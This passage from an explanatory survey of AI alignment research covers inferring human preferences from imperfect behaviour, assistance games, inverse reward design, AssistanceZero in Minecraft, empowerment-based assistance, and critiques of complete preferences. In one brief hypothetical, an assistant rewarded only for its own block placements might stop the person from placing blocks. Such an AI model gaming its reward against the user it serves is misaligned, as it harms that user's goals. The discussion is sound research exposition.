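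The successes are also smaller than they look, because every planner in the table was a neural network that planned only approximately. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning algorithm, which scored 98.1% when inferring rewards from the perfect demonstrator, compared with about 87% for the learned planner. The exact algorithm beat both learning methods on all five demonstrators that had a bias but no noise, although it made no allowance for their biases. Biased demonstrators usually still ended up at the best square, and knowing its location was nearly enough to do well. The exact algorithm did very badly with some of the noisy demonstrators, scoring 8.7% on the Boltzmann-rational one. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases did help, but that planning approximately reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it.

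To use known rewards with real people, researchers would need tasks in which they are sure what someone wants. Filan mentioned that economists do this by paying people in lottery tickets. If a person maximizes expected utility and wants to win, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one. This could reveal her biases in small gambles, but Shah and colleagues said that assuming people plan alike across tasks is a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different areas.

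By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed with Filan that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable default, though he still thought it would probably lead to the wrong reward function when people make systematic mistakes.

### Mistakes that reveal a preference

To check whether a machine has found a person's reward function, researchers have to know it already. This makes experiments on real people difficult, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*. Researchers could ask people to describe their reward functions and then try to predict these descriptions from behavior. But the descriptions could themselves be biased, and if the researchers misjudged how, they would "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences." Chan and colleagues therefore used simulated people. Researchers who study real people usually set the goal themselves, for example by asking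 participants to play a game with known rules.

Chan and colleagues took the equation that a perfect planner uses to value its options and changed one part at a time to simulate people with different biases. Some of these simulated people were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, and some believed they had more control over events than they did. The machine was given each person's exact planner. The tests used 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every type of bias except a model of how people weigh gains against losses, there was some strength at which the machine learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person.

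A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver has to merge into a lane, and the machine tries to infer which of four reward functions she has. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the same two cars whichever reward function she has, and the machine learns almost nothing. If she plans only three steps ahead, she swerves off the road to overtake when she cares enough about speed, and merges when she doesn't. The machine then learns about as much as it would by ruling out two of the four reward functions.

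The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the machine treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one farther away. A machine that assumes she saw both will conclude that the small one is worth nearly as much.

Machines often didn't need to know the bias precisely. In many cases, a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or that modeled short-sightedness with the wrong formula, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots. This is another form of teaching, like Harriet making one paperclip and one staple, and it works only if the robot knows the person is doing it.

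### How far a wrong model leads the machine astray

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured how the error in the inferred reward function grows with the error in the planner. They proved that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the planner can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

Suppose Harriet can set a lamp anywhere from 0 (dim) to 1 (bright), and Robbie assumes she is Boltzmann-rational. She likes dim light, but she is a billion times likelier than Robbie's model predicts to choose a setting in a window around 0.9 that is only a trillionth wide. She lands in the window less than once in a thousand tries, so Robbie's model describes her almost perfectly. But if the only setting Robbie sees is in that window, he concludes that she likes bright light. The theorem covers any set of observed actions, provided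 that people choose from a continuous range. A person could fit the assumed planner as closely as you like and still mislead the machine badly.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the tic would have to affect exactly the actions that the machine observes. Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming, roughly, that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. The expected squared error in the reward function is then at most 2/*c* times the average gap between the planner's predictions and the person's behavior, where *c* measures how strongly behavior responds to the reward. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, although it seems natural.

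Hong and colleagues then tested the pattern on ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. They then gave the machine a series of planners, ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation itself. As the planners got closer to the imitation, the inferred position became steadily more accurate, and small errors in the planner never produced large errors in the position.

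This is encouraging, since real mistakes could have behaved like Harriet's tic. But the researchers had placed the pad, so they knew the answer, and they improved the planner by mixing in imitation of the players. The experiment therefore measures how much a better planner would help, but it does not show how to build one when nobody knows what people want. The unknown was a single number, and the theorems assume that a correct planner would identify the reward function. Hong and colleagues add that in some environments even a small error in the reward function can cause a large loss, so their limit does not apply to the harm a machine might do.

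One type of mistake, holding false beliefs about the world, may not need to be modeled. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives a small simulated example in which two people want a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid but choose different paths because they have different beliefs about the environment. They judge each stretch of path by the reward along it plus the reward they expect afterward. A learning method that estimates rewards and expectations separately recovers the same reward function from both people. This works because the method assumes that each person makes a noisily rational choice given her beliefs, so that her errors lie only in what she expects.

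### Habits in real play

Many mistakes are habits. Suppose one route to work is worth 2 units more to Harriet than another, but she has taken the worse route four days in a row. With λ = 1, the ordinary Boltzmann model gives the worse route a probability of 12% every morning, whatever she did before. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of single choices. In their model, a person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, and she keeps whichever one she has. The probability of a policy π is proportional to exp(λ × *J*(π)), where *J*(π) is the policy's average total reward.

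Suppose Harriet can have only three policies, which take the worse route on 10%, 50% or 90% of days. If we score each policy by its average reward per day, their initial probabilities are 61%, 27% and 12%. After she takes the worse route four days in a row, the probability of the 90% policy rises to 82%, and the chance that she will take the worse route again on the fifth day is 83%.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested this model on recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They tried to predict each player's next action from the earlier ones in three kitchens. The ordinary Boltzmann model and a model of perfect play did no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate people on other recordings of the same kitchens. The policy model started with no human data and adapted to each player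 within a game of less than three minutes.

This is good evidence that a general rule about mistakes can describe real people, at least when they play fairly well. But Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the reward function, since the players were known to want to deliver soup. They point out that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it can't be relied on to infer the reward from behavior. They expect their model to infer rewards better, but they left this for later work.

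In the two-route example, suppose Robbie considers it equally likely that the route Harriet has been taking is worth 2 units more or 2 units less to her than the other. After four days, the ordinary model would make Robbie 99.97% sure that she prefers it, while the policy model would make Robbie only 81% sure. With the policy model, more days on the same route could never raise Robbie's confidence above 83%, because habit would explain them almost as well as preference. Robbie would avoid the false confidence that misled it when Harriet kept putting off her paper, and would still have a reason to ask her which route she prefers.

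### What people leave behind

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the idea behind Russell's vases on tables by inferring a person's preferences from a single snapshot of her surroundings. Their algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the snapshot most likely, accounting for every way she could have brought about what the robot sees.

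Suppose a vase has stood in Harriet's hallway for 100 days. If she didn't care about it, she would have a 2% chance of breaking it each day, and the vase would have a 13% chance of lasting the 100 days. If she did care, her daily chance of breaking it would be 0.1%, and the vase would have a 90% chance of lasting. If Robbie first thought the two cases equally likely, Robbie would be 87% sure that she cares after finding the vase intact.

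In several small simulated environments, Shah and colleagues combined an explicit instruction with what the robot inferred from a snapshot of its surroundings. A robot told only to go to a purple door went around a vase in its way. It also spared a toy train, whereas a robot that penalized every change in its surroundings broke the train at once to keep it from moving. With no instructions, the robot saw apples in a basket and harvested more. In another test, the person had started with two batteries and had one left, and her toy train was still running. The robot put in the remaining battery to keep the train running. But it had also concluded that she disliked batteries, because the snapshot gave it little evidence to tell this apart from wanting the train to run. The error did no harm here, but the same robot might throw away her spare batteries.

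The method failed when a vase stood far from the person's usual route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase gave the robot no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The successes also depended on strong assumptions. The robot assumed that she was Boltzmann-rational, and it already knew exactly how the environment worked and had a list of relevant features written by the researchers.

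In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot could reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet has no footprints, the robot can infer that people have deliberately kept off it.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a hand-written list of features and for checking every possible past. It used neural networks trained to simulate backward from the snapshot. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, the program inferred how the cheetah had got there and learned to balance the same way. The snapshots came from trained programs, not from people with biases. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that finds Bob's room messy could not easily infer how clean he would like it, because he may have been too busy to tidy up. He may also be weak-willed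 or not mind the mess, so the 2018 problem applies to inferring preferences from the state of a room as well as from actions.

### Language models in place of people

A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing and can imitate many kinds of people, so it might supply the missing model of how preferences lead to behavior. Using one would also make experiments easier to check, because researchers can specify its preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instructed language models to act as people with particular priorities. It then fitted a model that combines a utility function with mechanisms for departing from the best choice, so that the fitted model can attribute some behavior to preferences and some to error.

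Preferences inferred from simple tasks did not consistently explain what the language models did in strategic situations, where several goals compete and the outcome depends on others. Researchers who test people's preferences in simple choices and apply the results to complicated ones may face the same problem. But the experiment can't establish that they do, because evidence that simulated populations behave like real ones is mixed. The models' instructions are also an imperfect standard for checking the inferred preferences, because a model told to have certain priorities may not act on them.

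*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models copy human choices even when those choices don't reflect what people prefer, and even when the text explicitly calls the behavior a bias. It examines both tendencies in four studies. Psychology papers about human biases might therefore make language models more biased. This could be a problem for Armstrong's optimistic scenario, in which a machine uses such papers to learn which human actions are mistakes. A language model could still recognize a mistake in Harriet's behavior while making the same mistake itself, but researchers would have to test this ability separately.

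A model can fit behavior closely without identifying which parts of it are mistakes. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits a model to each agent's choices in a game, using separate parameters for how the agent updates its beliefs and for its bias. The fitted model reproduces both the beliefs and the biases well. Bias here means favoring an action more than the agent's beliefs justify, which an agent that liked the action would also do.

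## Can an assistant help without knowing the complete preferences?

If researchers can't always tell a habit from a preference, machines may have to help people without knowing exactly what they want. This is often possible, because a machine only needs to distinguish between reward functions that would lead it to act differently next. When Harriet reaches toward two cups side by side, the robot Robbie can start moving its arm toward both before it knows which one she wants. Robbie can ask about the differences that matter now, postpone decisions that depend on other differences, and act cautiously when it can neither ask nor wait.

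*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan that people in alignment had considered by 2019. The plan was to take a large database of human behavior, such as the internet, use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI to maximize it. This requires the correct reward function before the machine does anything. CHAI (2020), Russell's center, instead described a model in which the machine receives information about preferences from the person while it is running.

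### Learning first, or learning while helping

Shah, Russell and eight colleagues compared assistance games with reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). A reward learning system has two parts. One gathers evidence and estimates the reward function, and the estimate can be a set of probabilities. The other uses that estimate to maximize expected reward, without asking anything further. In an assistance game, a single policy does both jobs, so the machine can plan for what it expects to learn later.

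Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is still at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose the robot, Robbie, is baking for Harriet, who gets home at six and wants to eat at seven. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie take another. Her favorite filling is worth 9 to her, any other filling is worth 3, and eating an hour late subtracts 2. Robbie assigns a 40% probability to apple and 30% to each of the others.

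| Robbie's plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess apple and bake the whole pie now | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 |
| Wait for Harriet, ask her, then start baking | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Make the crust now, ask her at six, then add the filling | 9 |

A reward-learning system can follow only the first two plans, because it must finish learning before it starts to act. Shah and his co-authors proved that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two phases, one for communicating and one for acting. An assistant that can act while it is still learning can also follow any plan available to a reward learner, so given the same prior and the same model of Harriet, the best assistant never does worse than the best reward learner.

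As with the kitchen, Robbie should ask only if the answer is worth more than the trouble of interrupting Harriet. Once the crust is ready, the answer is worth 9 − 5.4 = 3.6. An answer that couldn't change what Robbie does is worth nothing, even if it would reveal a lot about her.

Shah imagined a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function before it does anything. It asks when she likes to have dinner, then what color she would paint her house, then where she would want to hide if aliens landed from Mars. An assistant would leave the last question until an invasion seemed likely. A complete reward function covers even such unlikely cases, so a machine could be far from identifying it and still bake the pie its owner wants.

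An assistant can also learn from what people do while it is helping them. If Harriet starts collecting ingredients, Robbie can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A standard IRL system would watch her make a whole cake before helping with the next one.

Shah said that the paper compares mathematically optimal agents and does not address how to build them. The argument also takes Robbie's model of Harriet for granted. As in the off-switch game, Robbie must assume something about her planner, in this case that people usually name the pie they would enjoy.

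### The lava that nobody mentioned

Sometimes the machine can't ask the person what they want and has only a reward function that a designer wrote earlier. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situation she had in mind when she wrote it.

In one well-known example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function for gold, dirt and grass, and it works well in a landscape that has nothing else. The robot is then used in a landscape with lava, which she never considered. Her reward function gives lava no penalty, so a robot that followed it literally would drive straight through.

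The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states, that designers tend to choose reward functions that make the robot behave well, by their true preferences, in the training environment. The robot's behavior there depended on how the designer scored grass, so the robot can infer that she really dislikes it. But the training environment had no lava, so her true opinion of lava had no effect on how well any reward function worked there. Reading her reward function therefore doesn't change the robot's probabilities for the value of lava.

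Uncertainty about the designer's preferences does not by itself make the robot careful. Suppose the robot thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth +3, 0 or −3 to the designer, and that a detour is worth −1. The average value of crossing is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives through the lava, just as the literal robot did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot cautious in a separate step, by having it plan in a risk-averse way. If it judges each route by its worst possible value, the lava scores −3 and the detour −1, so it takes the detour.

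Uncertainty produces caution without this extra step if the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. If the worst case were −9 instead of −3, crossing would be worth −2 on average, and any robot that maximized expected reward would take the detour, which is worth −1. Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask when it can, as in the off-switch game. With the worst case at −3, an answer would let it cross when the lava is worth +3 or 0 and take the detour otherwise, for an average of (3 + 0 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 instead of 0.

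Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported results suggesting that their approach can reduce harmful side effects and make robots less likely to exploit loopholes in a reward function. But a risk-averse robot that avoids whatever its designer forgot to mention would also avoid a paved road, even if it were the best route to the gold. The robot must also be able to recognize lava as something new. If its sensors and categories don't distinguish lava from dirt, the designer's reward function will seem to cover lava already.

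### One agent and a hidden goal

A robot that waits, asks and acts at the right times has to plan around information it doesn't have yet. Shah and his co-authors showed how to turn this into a problem for one agent. Suppose Robbie has a fixed model of Harriet, with probabilities for what she will do in each situation given each possible goal. Robbie can then treat her as part of its environment, and her goal, θ, as a part it can't see. Her actions become clues to θ, and the shared reward becomes Robbie's reward.

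The result is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting without seeing everything relevant. The 2016 reduction covered the choice of both players' policies. This one takes Harriet's policy as given and solves for Robbie's best response, which is simpler but does not specify where the model of Harriet comes from.

Even this simpler problem is hard. A chess program can choose a move from the current position alone, but Robbie's best action depends on its probabilities for θ, which depend on everything Harriet has done. If Robbie and Harriet each have ten possible actions, there are 100 combinations at every step and 10 billion possible histories after five steps. To plan exactly, Robbie would have to work out what it would believe and do after each history.

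Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, note in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks because of such difficulties. Most earlier work had used small grid worlds where the person had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues based a much larger assistance game on *Minecraft*, a video game in which players build things from blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location can hold one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few actions are available at any moment. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect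 one loses 1.

The assistant can help without ever settling on one house. It can do some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, while knowing very little about the house, but others, such as the final decorations, require more specific knowledge. Suppose the assistant thinks a block has probability *p* of belonging in an empty location. If a correct block is worth +1 and a wrong one −1, placing it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, leaving aside any effect on later moves. At 90% this is +0.8, so the assistant should build, and at 30% it is −0.4, so it should wait.

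PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it receives, failed at this. Laidlaw and colleagues paired it with a program that imitated human players. The assistant built 0% of the house, and the simulated person needed 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone. The researchers think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on what the person did and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the assistant mainly learned that placing blocks tends to be a mistake, so it learned to do almost nothing.

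With several adjustments, PPO built 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, predicts the goal separately from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules and the full board position. An assistant isn't told what the person will do next or which blocks will earn points, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. The network predicts which blocks belong in the house by giving 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each location, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These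 are enough because the score is a sum over locations. AssistanceZero uses the predictions to simulate sequences of moves, picks a move, and updates its predictions as the person builds.

With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off its look-ahead after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

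Laidlaw and colleagues then looked for a better model of the human player. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared them with eight programs. Two of the programs tried to maximize the reward, one of them by approximating Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Programs that only imitated people predicted single actions well but built too slowly. The best programs combined imitation with planning and finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, close to the 80% that people finished.

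The researchers used one of these programs to train the final assistant, then compared that assistant with two others they built the way companies build language models. The first learned to predict what a person would do next, like software that completes a programmer's code. The second started from the first and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated sessions.

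| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| Predicts the person | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

The comparison leaves out the last stage of training for most chatbots, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues thought the method would be hard to apply here, because nobody can easily say whether a single step to the left is better than a step up. The experiment therefore does not show that assistance games beat that method.

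In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

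This is the best evidence so far that a machine can help people by keeping track of what they might want. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models the same way, with chat messages as actions and written task descriptions as the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect the assistant to ask more clarifying questions and to have less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would know the real task. They have not yet tested this. The model playing the user would also need to make the same sorts of mistakes as people, and the studies of language models give little reason to assume it would.

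### What anyone can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but there is no proof that it finds a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) proves guarantees for a simpler game that repeats over many rounds. In each round, Harriet has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes one action. Robbie sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Their *assistance regret* is how far their total reward falls short of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds.

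Finding the best pair is hard even with full information about the game. Suppose Harriet can ring one of two bells and Robbie can cook one of three dishes, so at most two dishes can be on the menu. She has six equally likely moods. Pasta suits moods 1, 2 and 3, curry suits 4, 5 and 6, and stew suits 1, 2, 4 and 5. The best menu is pasta and curry, which covers all six. A quick method that adds the most popular dish first would choose stew, then either of the others, and cover only five.

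If a conjecture that most computer scientists accept is true, no efficient method can always find the best menu when there are many bells and dishes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward in general, and their own algorithms approach that limit. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, Harriet and Robbie would eventually average at least about 0.57 with these algorithms.

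Harriet's algorithm uses her past preferences to work out a plan for both players. She follows her half and rarely changes the plan. For each of her actions, Robbie records how well each of its responses has worked, and it adjusts when her plan changes. Ignoring constants, their average shortfall from the 63% target is about 0.1 per round after ten thousand rounds and 0.01 after a hundred million. If they agree beforehand on a code that Harriet can use to announce a new plan, the shortfalls after the same numbers of rounds are about 0.01 and 0.0001.

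The guarantee allows Harriet's preferences to change, but not in response to what the players have done. If an opponent could choose each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds, no learning algorithm could keep the shortfall small. In one such game, with three preferences and two signals, the best fixed pair of policies would satisfy Harriet in at least two thirds of the rounds, while the opponent could limit the learners to half. People's tastes do change in response to what machines offer them, but usually not in the way that is worst for the machine, so ordinary changes may be much easier to handle.

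Real people also won't run the algorithm that the theorem prescribes for Harriet. In the model, Robbie sees the reward after every round, so it can learn which responses work without any theory of her mistakes. Outside the model, it would see only her reactions and would again have to interpret them.

People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a game in which a person repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs she has to learn, and a robot makes the final choice after seeing hers. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* calls it probably the simplest assistance game of this kind. In simulations, a robot with a correct model of how the person learned helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences and only made random mistakes could do worse than no robot. If Harriet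 ordered durian ice cream three times to find out whether she likes it, such a robot would conclude that she loves it.

### Helping without a reward function

Myers and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), object that an assistance game usually requires a model of what the person wants, and that a slightly wrong model can lead the assistant to harm her. Instead of inferring a reward function, their assistant tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is how much her actions can affect what happens.

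If the results of Harriet's actions are predictable, her empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. In a corridor with two open doors, she can reach two rooms, which is 1 bit. If Robbie unlocks two more doors, she can reach four rooms, which is 2 bits. Robbie has helped her without knowing anything about where she wants to go.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had already trained assistants to increase people's empowerment because inferring goals is hard when there are many of them or when nobody can list them. Their reward adds a general part, such as a penalty for collisions, to the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. Myers and colleagues point out that these earlier methods measured empowerment over only one time step, and they developed a way to estimate it over many.

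Looking further ahead can change what the assistant does. Suppose Harriet is ill in bed, and Robbie can either open a cupboard with eight kinds of cake or bring her a medicine. Choosing among eight cakes is 3 bits, and taking or leaving the medicine is 1 bit, so a robot that looks one step ahead opens the cupboard. Harriet could do far more over the next month if she were healthy, so a robot that looks further ahead brings the medicine.

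Empowerment is useful when the machine's list of possible goals omits the right one. The block-building Robbie that knew only shapes A and B would spoil Harriet's plain tower, while a robot that increased her options could hand her blocks. But a robot that only increases her options can't do the tasks she would rather have done for her. If she wanted a pie ready when she came home, the robot would leave her flour, fruit and a free oven instead of baking it.

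The approach also needs the normative assumption that more control over events is better for the person. Christiano had expected even a narrow machine to learn that people want to stay in control of their AI systems. Building in something like this wish from the start is sensible, but more control isn't always better. A cupboard full of cake gives a weak-willed dieter more options but makes her worse off, and a machine that never learns what she wants can't detect this.

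### From a house to a whole life

Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a machine can plan in an assistance game even when there are many possible goals. But the 2018 critics had already assumed the machine had unlimited computing power. They objected that behavior fits every reward function, and planning over more goals doesn't answer that objection.

The designers of the Minecraft game wrote the scoring rule and told the participants which house to build, so they supplied the information about goals that critics said behavior could not. They built their model of the human player from sessions in which they knew the goal, and Shah, Gundotra and colleagues likewise trained their planners on mazes with known rewards. The neural network learned to predict houses by comparing its predictions with the right answer, but nobody can give a machine Harriet's complete preferences to check its predictions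 against.

A machine also can't ignore irrelevant differences unless it knows which ones are relevant. Russell's household robot, about to cook the cat, would ask first only if it assigned some probability to the family loving the cat. This difficulty doesn't arise in Minecraft because the score depends only on the blocks in the grid. In real building work, almost anything could matter, including the neighbor's view, the noise and the money the owner was saving for something else.

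Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete representation of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for her. The losses occur because what the representation includes competes for resources with what it leaves out. If Harriet wants a bigger house and likes her garden, but a robot's objective includes only the house, the robot will keep building until there is no garden left. He identifies two remedies in theory, which are to limit how much the machine changes the world and to let the person keep revising the machine's objective.

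The second remedy is close to what the assistance game was meant to provide, and it is the strongest reason to think a machine can serve complete preferences without knowing them. It depends on Harriet noticing what is wrong while she can still change it. In the Minecraft study, people could immediately see a misplaced block and break it. Mistakes in a city plan might not appear for decades, when the people affected could not undo them as easily.

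## Do people have complete preferences to infer?

Every machine described so far is unsure which reward function Harriet has but assumes that she has one. In the formal game, θ exists before play begins, stays the same throughout and ranks every outcome on one scale. Robbie assigns probability only to functions of this kind, so if Harriet has no complete ranking, more evidence won't reveal this to Robbie and may make it confident of a ranking that doesn't exist. The 2018 critics mentioned this problem, but most of their arguments would hold even for someone with definite preferences. Later critics have made the problem their main objection.

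### Options that a person can't rank

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four claims that they find behind most alignment research:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximizing a utility or reward function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and engineers should design and analyze AI systems by this standard.
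3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

The assistance game builds in the third claim, and Russell's wider program uses versions of the others.

Suppose Harriet must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and distinguish it from indifference. If Harriet were indifferent, the offer of a slightly larger apartment in the second country would make her prefer to move. If she has a preferential gap, she still finds neither option better after the offer, although she prefers a larger apartment to a smaller one.

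No utility function can reproduce this pattern. If it gave one country a higher number than the other, she would have a preference between them. If it gave them equal numbers, the larger apartment would make moving the better option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can only approximate what people prefer.

Robbie's uncertainty about Harriet's preferences is not a substitute for letting them be incomplete. If Robbie thinks staying is equally likely to be worth 3 more or 3 less to Harriet than moving, the two options are equal on average. But if the larger apartment adds 0.1 to the value of moving, moving becomes better on average, and Robbie would move her if it had to decide alone. Robbie also expects its uncertainty to shrink as it learns. Suppose Harriet has to choose, so she tosses a coin and stays.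 A Boltzmann-rational person with λ = 1 would stay 95% of the time if staying were worth 3 more to her, and 5% of the time if it were worth 3 less. Robbie therefore becomes 95% sure that she prefers to stay, and has less reason to ask her the next time freedom and security conflict.

The usual argument for complete preferences is that other people could exploit anyone who lacked them. Suppose Harriet has arranged to move into the larger apartment. She prefers it to the smaller one, but has no preference between staying where she is and moving to either. She might agree to swap the larger apartment for staying, and then swap staying for the smaller apartment, which would leave her with something worse than she had at the start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with work by Thornley and Petersen, which shows that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has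 already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap. If this is right, neither people nor machines need complete preferences to be rational.

Some gaps in people's preferences come from missing information, as when Alice couldn't choose between becoming a librarian and a coal miner. Russell expects that in many cases a person would form a clear preference long before they finished watching movies of both lives. But someone could watch both to the end and still be unable to rank them, because one life had more freedom and the other more security. Under Russell's definition, they could say that they don't mind, which covers indifference but not being unable to compare the two lives.

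Incompleteness is a bigger problem for the formal model than for the aim. A machine could keep a set of reward functions for Harriet and treat one outcome as better than another only if every function in the set ranked it higher. It would still serve all the preferences she has, and every function in any plausible set would give human extinction a terrible score. But Russell could no longer hope to prove that a machine does nearly as well as possible for her, because if several possible lives are incomparable, none of them is the best.

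The machine would also need a new reason to consult her. Suppose a plan is worth +3 on one of her functions and −3 on another. Vetoing it gives 0 on both, which is neither better nor worse than going ahead. The off-switch theorem therefore gives the machine no reason to wait for her decision. Its designers would have to add a rule that leaves such cases to her.

### The reasons behind a ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from more basic values and reasons. If Harriet turns down a job, her choice shows that she ranked it below the alternative, but not why. If she disliked the commute, she would take the job once the office moved closer, but if she thought the company dishonest, she would still refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling her decision in three steps: she judges each option separately by each of her values, weighs those judgments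 against one another where she can, and then acts, leaving some options unranked.

A defender could put honesty and commuting time into the reward function as separate features. The critics reply that this still assumes a common scale. They add that a machine can't directly observe a quality such as helpfulness, because it has to infer what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped.

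This objection does threaten the aim, because if preferences are only evidence of a person's values, Russell's first principle gives machines the wrong objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have each AI system follow standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should admit what it doesn't know about the person, put her values ahead of a passing request, and refuse to harm others. When she can't rank her options, it should help her make an informed choice without deciding for her which is best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against price.

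In practice, the two proposals overlap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the Berkeley group with the idea that an assistant should be uncertain about a person's preferences, and they accept that this uncertainty might make a utility maximizer safe. Their own assistant must also learn what each user prefers, so it faces the 2018 problem. They hope to reduce that problem by assuming that people's mistakes come from sensible use of limited thinking time.

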